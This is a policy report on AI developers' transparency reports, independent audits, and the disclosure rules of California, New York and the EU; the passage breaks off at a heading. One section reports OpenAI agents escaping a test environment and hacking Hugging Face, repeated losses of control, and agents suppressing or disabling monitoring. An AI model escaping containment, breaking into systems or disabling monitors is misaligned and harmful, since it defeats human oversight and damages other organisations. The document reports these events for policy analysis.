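# Transparency reports from frontier AI developers, and whether independent audits make them more reliable

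## What a transparency report is and what an audit of it can show

A transparency report is a document in which an AI developer publishes facts about its models, the risks they pose and what the company does about those risks. The reports matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many of these companies publish one with each new model and call it a system card or model card. Many also publish a frontier AI framework, the company's own rules for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework as of May 2025. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses how much risk its models pose at a given time and argues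 for that assessment.

Developers first published transparency reports voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union now require some of this reporting by law, and an Illinois law is the first to add an annual audit of frontier developers. How useful an outside audit is depends on what goes wrong in the reports and what the auditor has to examine.

### Who reads the reports

Regulators read transparency reports to see whether a developer has met its duties. Business customers and insurers use them to judge the risks of building on a model or insuring it, and researchers use them to compare test results across models. Investors now read them too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic, in its filing to go public, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Competitors have a stake because,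 as Homewood and colleagues point out, Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what other companies have already released. The reports also matter inside a company, where directors and staff on other projects often cannot see whether colleagues follow the framework.

A single text serves this range of readers badly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to display AI test results. Drawing on interviews with users, it offers two versions of each card, a detailed one for researchers and a plain-language summary for regulators and other non-specialists.

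None of these readers can check much for themselves. An outsider can question the public version of a model but cannot see unreleased models, the full set of internal tests, or the discussion that led to a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of the secrecy is legitimate. Developers hold back details of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, because those details could help an attacker. Even a reader who had all this information would often need specialist training to judge it.

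### One report per model, or one per company

Most current reporting duties apply to individual models. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required items. The statute's yearly duty applies to large developers, which must review their frameworks at least once every twelve months. They must also send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

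An annual report on the whole company could cover risks that a report on one model leaves out. A developer runs many systems at once, including research models, versions for particular customers with different safeguards, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a check can be right about the flagship model and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. A check that finds the public service well defended could likewise miss poorly guarded model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards. But an annual report may come too late for customers, who decide whether to use a model when it comes out.

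### How a report can fail

Auditors look for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large enough to change what a reasonable reader would conclude. A transparency report can mislead in at least five ways, some much easier to catch than others.

- A statement can be false. California forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, though a developer escapes liability if it spoke in good faith and reasonably. An auditor can compare the statement with the company's records.
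- The report can leave something out. Wan (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies tend to disclose test results but give little on their methods, on the part outsiders played, or on how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that last item a reader cannot tell ability from memory.
- The results can be selective. A developer that ran ten tests and published the four most reassuring has written nothing false. Only someone with the list of all ten can see the problem.
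- The wording can be too vague to test. In the plain-language version of *Evaluation Cards*, one standard warning reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Prompting can change a score a good deal, so a bare number means little.
- The report can go stale. Developers alter filters, instructions and tools around a model after release, and Brundage and colleagues think an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

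An audit done on the day a report is published can catch false statements, as well as omissions and selective reporting if the auditor sees enough information. It can't account for changes that come later.

### What the audit terms mean

Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI* that people in the field often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the confusion leads people to expect different things from the same exercise.

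An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Before some recent releases, for example, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested models and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

In an audit, an independent body with access to non-public evidence checks a company's statements or practices against a stated standard. In an early AI example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's work among the first audits at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. Homewood and colleagues would probably call it a review, since they reserve "audit" for more formal checks, typically against legal duties. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, recommends outside assessments that help confirm safety claims,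 but expressly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from its guidance.

Testing a model is a different job from auditing a report. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes generating facts, for example by measuring a model's hacking skill, from analysing evidence, as METR did in its review of the sabotage report. Shlegeris suspects that when the risks are greatest, outsiders will generate only a small part of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. If so, an auditor's conclusions will rest largely on material that the audited company supplied.

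A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law or its own framework requires. If a framework promises a test for bioweapons knowledge before every release, the auditor checks whether the test was run and when. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both promised to commission audits of this kind. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework, if followed, would reduce the risk enough. The non-profit SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management are close to adequacy assessments, although SaferAI works from public evidence. The difference matters because a company with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit by doing what that framework promises.

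Certification is an independent body's formal confirmation that a company or product meets a standard. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Under a stricter rule, certification before publication, a developer could not publish its report until an independent body had approved it.

Audits also differ in depth. An auditor giving reasonable assurance states that the report is fair, while one giving limited assurance states only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise (FRAS Canada, *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*).

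Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides an example of the weaker form. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* of June 2026 covers Alphabet's figures for energy, emissions and water. The accountants analysed the numbers, questioned the responsible staff and studied the data systems, and concluded that they were "not aware of any material modifications" the figures needed. They added that their review gave substantially less assurance than a full examination, and that they had reached no conclusion on the rest of Alphabet's environmental report. Google has separately published an estimate of the energy that a typical prompt to its Gemini chatbot uses, with a note that nobody independent has verified it. A reader who knew only that "Google's energy figures have assurance" could easily assume that the accountants had reviewed this estimate too.

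In an examination, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance. For METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an outside auditor examined the platform METR uses to run its model tests. SOC 2 is a common form of report on a service company's controls, such as those that protect data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, here August 1, 2025, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a Type 2 report on its ChatGPT services. That is a deeper check than Alphabet's, but it covers OpenAI's controls and is not evidence for anything OpenAI has written about the dangers of its models.

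### How an audit can add value

An audit can make reports more reliable in three ways: it can detect errors, deter them, and let honest companies be believed.

The most direct benefit of an audit is detection, because an outside reviewer may notice lapses that the company overlooked. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. They also list the risk that staff censor themselves when a reviewer is present.

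A company that expects an audit has a reason to test more carefully and write more accurately before the audit begins. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees perform better when they anticipate an audit, but the research does not concern AI developers. For AI developers the effect is still a plausible guess, and Brundage and colleagues write only that the prospect of review "may" encourage earlier investment in safeguards.

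The remaining benefit of an audit goes to careful companies. Being careful costs money, but a careless rival can publish the same reassuring sentences for almost nothing. If readers cannot tell the two companies apart, the careless one gains an advantage by spending less, a problem that economists call adverse selection. An audit helps the careful company only if the careless one would have trouble passing it.

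Auditors often see confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. It protects trade secrets, but readers have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a share m of all reports is materially wrong. When a report is wrong, an auditor finds and reports the error with probability q, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, it gives a clean opinion. What is the chance that a report with a clean opinion is still materially wrong?

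Take 1,000 reports, 200 of them wrong, so that m is 20%. If q is 48%, the auditor catches 96 of the 200 and misses 104. The 800 sound reports also pass, which makes 904 clean opinions. Of these, 104 are undeserved, or 11.5%. In general the chance of error after a clean opinion is

m(1 − q) / (1 − mq).

If an auditor finds just 10% of errors, a clean audit lowers the chance that the report contains an error only slightly, from 20% to 18.4%.

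The formula holds m fixed, so it leaves out deterrence. Suppose that the prospect of an audit halves the share of wrong reports:

| Reports wrong before the audit (m) | Errors the auditor finds (q) | Wrong despite a clean opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 48% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 48% | 5.5% |

On these figures, halving the errors helps the reader more than raising detection from 10% to 48%. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because companies have little reason to fear an auditor who rarely finds anything.

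The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. If the auditor with a q of 48% also wrongly faulted one sound report in ten, it would fault 80 honest companies along with the 96 that deserved it, and an adverse opinion would be wrong 45% of the time. The value of q also depends on the kind of error. Brundage and colleagues expect lighter audits to catch honest mistakes more readily than deliberate deception, so deliberate errors would make up a larger share of those left after such an audit.

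Even the best audit does not help with matters that its standard leaves out. Alphabet's 2025 emissions from purchased energy, mostly electricity, were 15.1 million tonnes based on the average mix of the local grids, or 2.8 million tonnes after credit for its renewable energy purchases. The standard permits both methods and both totals passed the accountants' review, but the review could not establish which total better describes the company's effect on the climate. AI laws have similar gaps. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York statutes do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, so an auditor could correctly check a developer against either law and overlook those harms entirely.

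## What California, New York and the European Union make developers disclose

### The voluntary record

Until 2026, frontier developers in the United States decided for themselves what to publish about a new model. Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, did promise the White House in July 2023 to publish a report with each significant new model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

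In 2025, developers published reports late or not at all for several major models. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, at the start of February and published its system card about three weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, publicly available in late March and published a brief model card in mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in late August.

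Google described its March release as experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both explanations may have been sincere, but the promises were loose enough that each company could decide for itself whether it had to publish a report.

### What California requires with a new model

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, turned the promise into a legal duty. The law grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Experts wrote the report at the governor's request and based its principles on "trust but verify". In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

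The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a report once it makes such a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that released a frontier model to the general public would find it hard to delay the report by calling the release experimental, although the exception for evaluation leaves some room to try. A company could also avoid the duty by staying below 10^26 operations, and outsiders cannot check the figure if the company keeps it private. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether people outside the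 company can verify who falls under them.

Every frontier developer must publish seven facts for each new or substantially modified model: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these covers the model's dangers, and a small developer could meet the whole requirement in half a page.

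Large developers, those whose revenue together with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of four more things:

- The developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control.
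- The results of those assessments.
- The extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act doesn't oblige a developer to use any, so "none" is a lawful answer.
- Any other steps the developer took to follow its framework for this model.

In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act provides no template and sets no minimum for a summary. It doesn't specify any tests either, so a company that runs few tests will have few results to summarise. Developers also choose the thresholds at which a model's abilities become a concern. They even decide, in part, what counts as "substantially modified", because each large developer's framework explains how it determines when a change is big enough to need a new report.

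### California's rules on frameworks, secrets and false statements

The framework matters more under SB 53 than when it was voluntary, because a large developer must now comply with what it publishes. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year but need not change it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

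Requiring companies to keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic responded to the act in December 2025 by publishing a separate compliance framework, while keeping its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. A reader or auditor who wants to know whether Anthropic has broken California law therefore has to start from the compliance framework.

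Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the full version for five years, but the act does not require them to send it to anyone. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but a customer reading the report when it is published has only the company's description of what was removed.

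For large developers, the ban on materially false or misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and also how they have carried out their framework and whether they have complied with it. A large developer that writes "we completed all the tests our framework requires" therefore takes a legal risk if the claim is untrue and the company had no reasonable basis for it.

Large developers send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could publish redacted versions with little extra work, since they must already write the confidential ones. The paper also acknowledges that outsiders would find it hard to confirm such a report without access to the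 internal models and the systems around them.

SB 53 also requires incident reports and protects employees who report violations, which can expose some of what the transparency reports leave out. A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter.

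Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no report would break the law but face no fine under the act.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking the California act, with a few important differences. The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet reported under it.

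The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds for size and computing power as California's law and lists the same seven facts and four summaries for the report. Its rules on redactions, false statements and yearly framework reviews also match, so a company can publish one system card for both states. Both legislatures dropped a yearly outside audit that earlier bills had included.

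New York's framework requirement is slightly stricter. The developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. The difference could matter in court if a framework consists of general assurances. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or have enough facts to believe so. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act itself has no counterpart to California's whistleblower rules.

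The larger difference is that New York is creating an office to administer its law, within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The large developers will pay for the office. Each developer must file a statement with it, renew the statement every two years, and name its main owners and three contacts. The office can write rules, and may consider new reporting or publication requirements where they would help safety and transparency, so it could ask for more detailed reports without going back to the legislature.

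The New York office may also share the confidential summaries on internal use with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state attorney general. California's act expressly permits officials to share incident reports and employees' reports, but doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. New York's attorney general, who can sue developers, is therefore more likely than California's to see those summaries.

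### What the European Union's Code asks for

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

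The Model Documentation Form, one of the Code's two reporting forms, describes the product. It covers the model's size and architecture, how customers can get it, its intended uses, how it was trained, where the training data came from and how it was selected, and the computing power and energy used. Each item is marked for the AI Office (the Commission's own AI regulator), national authorities, or companies that build the model into their products. Those companies receive their items without asking, while regulators have to request theirs. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form. The AI Act also requires every provider to publish a summary of the content it used for training, which neither American state does.

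The Safety and Security Model Report is closer to what California requires of large developers, but it goes much further. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must describe the model and its intended behavior, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the conditions under which that argument would fail. It must also explain how it identified and estimated each risk, what its tests found, how uncertain the results are, and which safeguards it put in place. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of testers' inputs and the model's responses.

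Random samples help a regulator judge a company's summary of its tests. A company can describe a test as thorough and its model as harmless, but a regulator who reads five exchanges can form some view of whether the questions were hard and whether the model's answers reflected its full ability. Five examples prove little on their own, but readers of most system cards can't count on getting that many.

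Signatories must send the report to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the EU market. If the Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately submits an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. Companies must update the report when the risk changes materially, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models. California requires no update until the developer substantially modifies the model.

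The public gets far less, because signatories publish a summarised version of their framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary must include a high-level account of the risk results and safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

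The Code also expects independent outsiders to test models with systemic risk before release. A signatory can go without them if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if an early and proper search found nobody qualified. If it used outside testers, it gives the AI Office any reports from them. Otherwise, it explains why not. The testers don't audit the Model Report, and nothing obliges them to tell the Office whether the company described their work fairly, although the Office can compare their reports with the Model Report.

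| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Public, in summary | Public, in summary | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Material change to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Same | Sent to the AI Office within five business days |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same, and the state must agree to any other schedule | No separate regular report |
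| Outside testing | Developer states how far it used any | Same | Expected, with two exceptions |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

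A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to about $300 million under the European Union's rules, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

In California, anyone can read the summary, but no regulator automatically receives the material behind it. In the EU, a regulator holds the detailed version, and the public may be given less than American readers are, though Europeans can also read the system cards that companies publish for California. Of the three systems, the EU's comes closest to providing an ongoing check on the reports, provided the regulator has the staff and the will to question them.

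### European enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office can request documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) adds that the office can restrict a model's sale in the EU, and that observers expected it to begin with safety and security problems common to all providers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

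The European Commission has not rushed to use its enforcement powers. Its AI Office had already spent a year receiving information from providers and discussing their risk work with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission describes these talks as the Office's "first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code by then.

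This may well be a sensible way to improve reports, because engineers can explain an odd test result more frankly to a regulator than in public, and a company can fix a gap before it becomes a violation. But outsiders cannot tell from a published summary whether the Office has challenged the full report, accepted it or not yet read it, so customers cannot assume that its silence means approval.

### The first year under SB 53

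Large developers had little trouble with the format of California's report. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep using the format of the system cards they published before the act, which already described tests under their own frameworks and named some of the outsiders who took part. The act's clearest contribution was to timing, because a large developer can now be fined for a delay like those of 2025 if the model is above the threshold.

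It is harder to establish whether the items are complete and true. Before the act took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the act has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this reading because it gives no office the job of checking each report against the list. An incomplete report is therefore discovered only if someone happens to notice.

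**GPT-5.3-Codex.** The first prominent allegation of a violation came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

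OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

The allegation was possible only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's risk level, so the disclosure did some good. But the dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, so an auditor with full access to the company could have confirmed which safeguards were running and still not known whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI also used the safety report to settle what the framework meant. If a company can interpret its framework in the same document that reports on compliance, it can choose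 a reading that its new model satisfies. SB 53 requires a public justification for a material change to the framework, but does not specify when a clarification counts as a change.

The year's most serious incident involved an unreleased model that no public report yet had to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI disclosed its part some days later. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions and that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model.

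SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer gives others access to a model, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish one for the unreleased model. Its framework did have to address internal use, and the company had to send the state its regular confidential summaries. It is less clear whether OpenAI also had to file an incident report, because an autonomous break-in at another company could fall outside the law's two relevant definitions of a critical safety incident. The first covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The second covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

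In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that he served the subpoena in late September as part of that investigation, while also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

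These are close to the wrongs described in SB 53, making a misleading statement about safety and failing to follow one's own rules. Yet the caption of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which may be because of the remedies. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he is challenging (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

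OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. The court has not yet decided the case.

Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own publications. Boone notes that the suit cites the company's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer. Mandatory reporting weakens that incentive, because omitting a required item is also a violation, but California requires few items and OpenAI's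 October disclosure seems to have gone beyond them.

The suit also bears on the hopeful claim in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports. If Bonta proves the allegations, OpenAI falsely reassured the public about internal testing despite the legal risk. Even if he fails, a company can give readers the wrong impression by leaving things out, and it has a strong incentive to leave out an embarrassing loss of control.

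In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the proposal might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, and a costly reporting rule could serve both.

The fullest study of how the act should work in practice is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, with Scott Singer as lead writer. Since working on it, one author has joined the state office that receives the confidential summaries, and another has joined Anthropic. The report presents SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. California therefore trusts the companies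 to design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

Ziosi and colleagues also write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That is hard to reconcile with the objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation, but each describes part of the law. California can investigate a claim after something has gone wrong, using the threat of penalties and evidence from whistleblowers, but it has no routine procedure for checking a report when nothing seems wrong. Even an investigation may yield little at first. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

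The Carnegie analysis calls SB 53 a first step. It recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also treats basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be. Until the state decides how much detail it requires, an auditor could confirm that a framework covers all ten topics but would have little basis for ruling that it covers them in too little detail.

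From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must publish one on what employees have disclosed. Both reports will give only combined figures without names, so readers won't be able to use them to check what any particular company says about itself.

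## Do common forms make companies comparable?

California and New York list the subjects a developer must report on, but each company chooses the wording, units and amount of detail. A customer may read two system cards that both discuss cyberattacks and still not know which model is better at carrying one out. A template that gave every company the same questions, definitions and units could help. The European Union already prescribes templates for online platforms' reports on content moderation. For AI developers, the G7 has tried a voluntary, self-reported questionnaire, and a group of academics has scored companies on what they disclose.

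### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan. Later that year it adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor who follows the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025.

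The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing systems
- publishing information about AI systems
- governing the company and handling incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- funding research on safety and social risks
- advancing wider human interests, such as digital literacy

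The reporting form for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) had one question that required a yes or no answer. Companies could answer nearly all the others in free text of any length, without giving figures. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the whole form would take three to four hours.

By the end of 2025 the OECD had published 25 reports. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea had all filed. The OECD publicly lists another 35 reports in 2026, up to November 19. Ten of these, including one from the Paris transit operator RATP, came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year.

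Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again in 2026, but nine of the original 25 organisations did not. The rules for the first version of the form required organisations to report at least every twelve months or risk removal from the list of participants (OECD, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The OECD now only invites yearly updates. Amazon is one of the nine, although OECD (2026) listed it in May among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file on a new version of the form. The French developer Mistral AI made the same pledge and had not filed by late November either. Meta and xAI appear in neither year's list, so the reports could not be used to compare all the leading developers, however good the answers were.

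The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Under the original rules, its staff confirmed that the organisation was eligible, that it had answered every question and that its links worked. The current disclaimer states that the OECD does not review or verify submissions before publishing them. The original rules allowed the OECD to remove a company that had filed inaccurate information or acted against its own report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem.

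### What readers found in the answers

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* presents a preliminary analysis of the first 20 submissions. Announcing the results, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The OECD had not verified the submissions, so these findings are best read as a summary of what companies claim to do.

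Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They reviewed 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the form. They thought the freedom to answer in any style had brought in a wide variety of organisations but made the answers hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered as AI developers, six answered as AI users, and the rest took some other approach.

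The answers also varied in detail. Most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. They described programmes for testing models but rarely gave error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and so invited general assurances. They also observed that companies under heavy public scrutiny, which had the most capacity to give detail, sometimes gave less and referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere.

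Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study with the Center for Democracy and Technology. One of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. One would expect these ties to make the study less critical of the companies, so its criticism is somewhat more credible.

### Two answers to one question

The form's first question was how the organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it on April 15, 2025, according to the OECD's site.

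OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains an answer of more than 300 words, in which the company says it scores models under its own framework. A model with a "High" score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before OpenAI develops it any further. The company also uses likelihood and impact to classify risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable. OpenAI then lists eight areas of concern, from help with biological attacks to privacy and bias.

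The corresponding answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one sentence referring the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's online Transparency Hub. Anthropic answered most of the form this way. Its report is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

These two reports don't show that OpenAI classifies risk more carefully than Anthropic, though a reader who had only the reports would probably conclude that it does. Anthropic had already published a framework with its own risk thresholds and declined to repeat it in its answer. OpenAI's longer answer defines an unacceptable risk as one above the company's tolerance but doesn't state what that tolerance is, so a reader could not use it to predict whether OpenAI would release a particular model.

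Linking to one up-to-date page, as Anthropic does, lets a company avoid publishing several versions that may contradict each other. But the company can change that page at any time, so someone who follows the link a year later may read a different answer from the one Anthropic gave in April 2025, and nothing in the report would show the change.

Both companies said yes when asked a yes-or-no question about whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Their answers can be compared directly, but readers learn almost nothing from them.

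### The 2026 version

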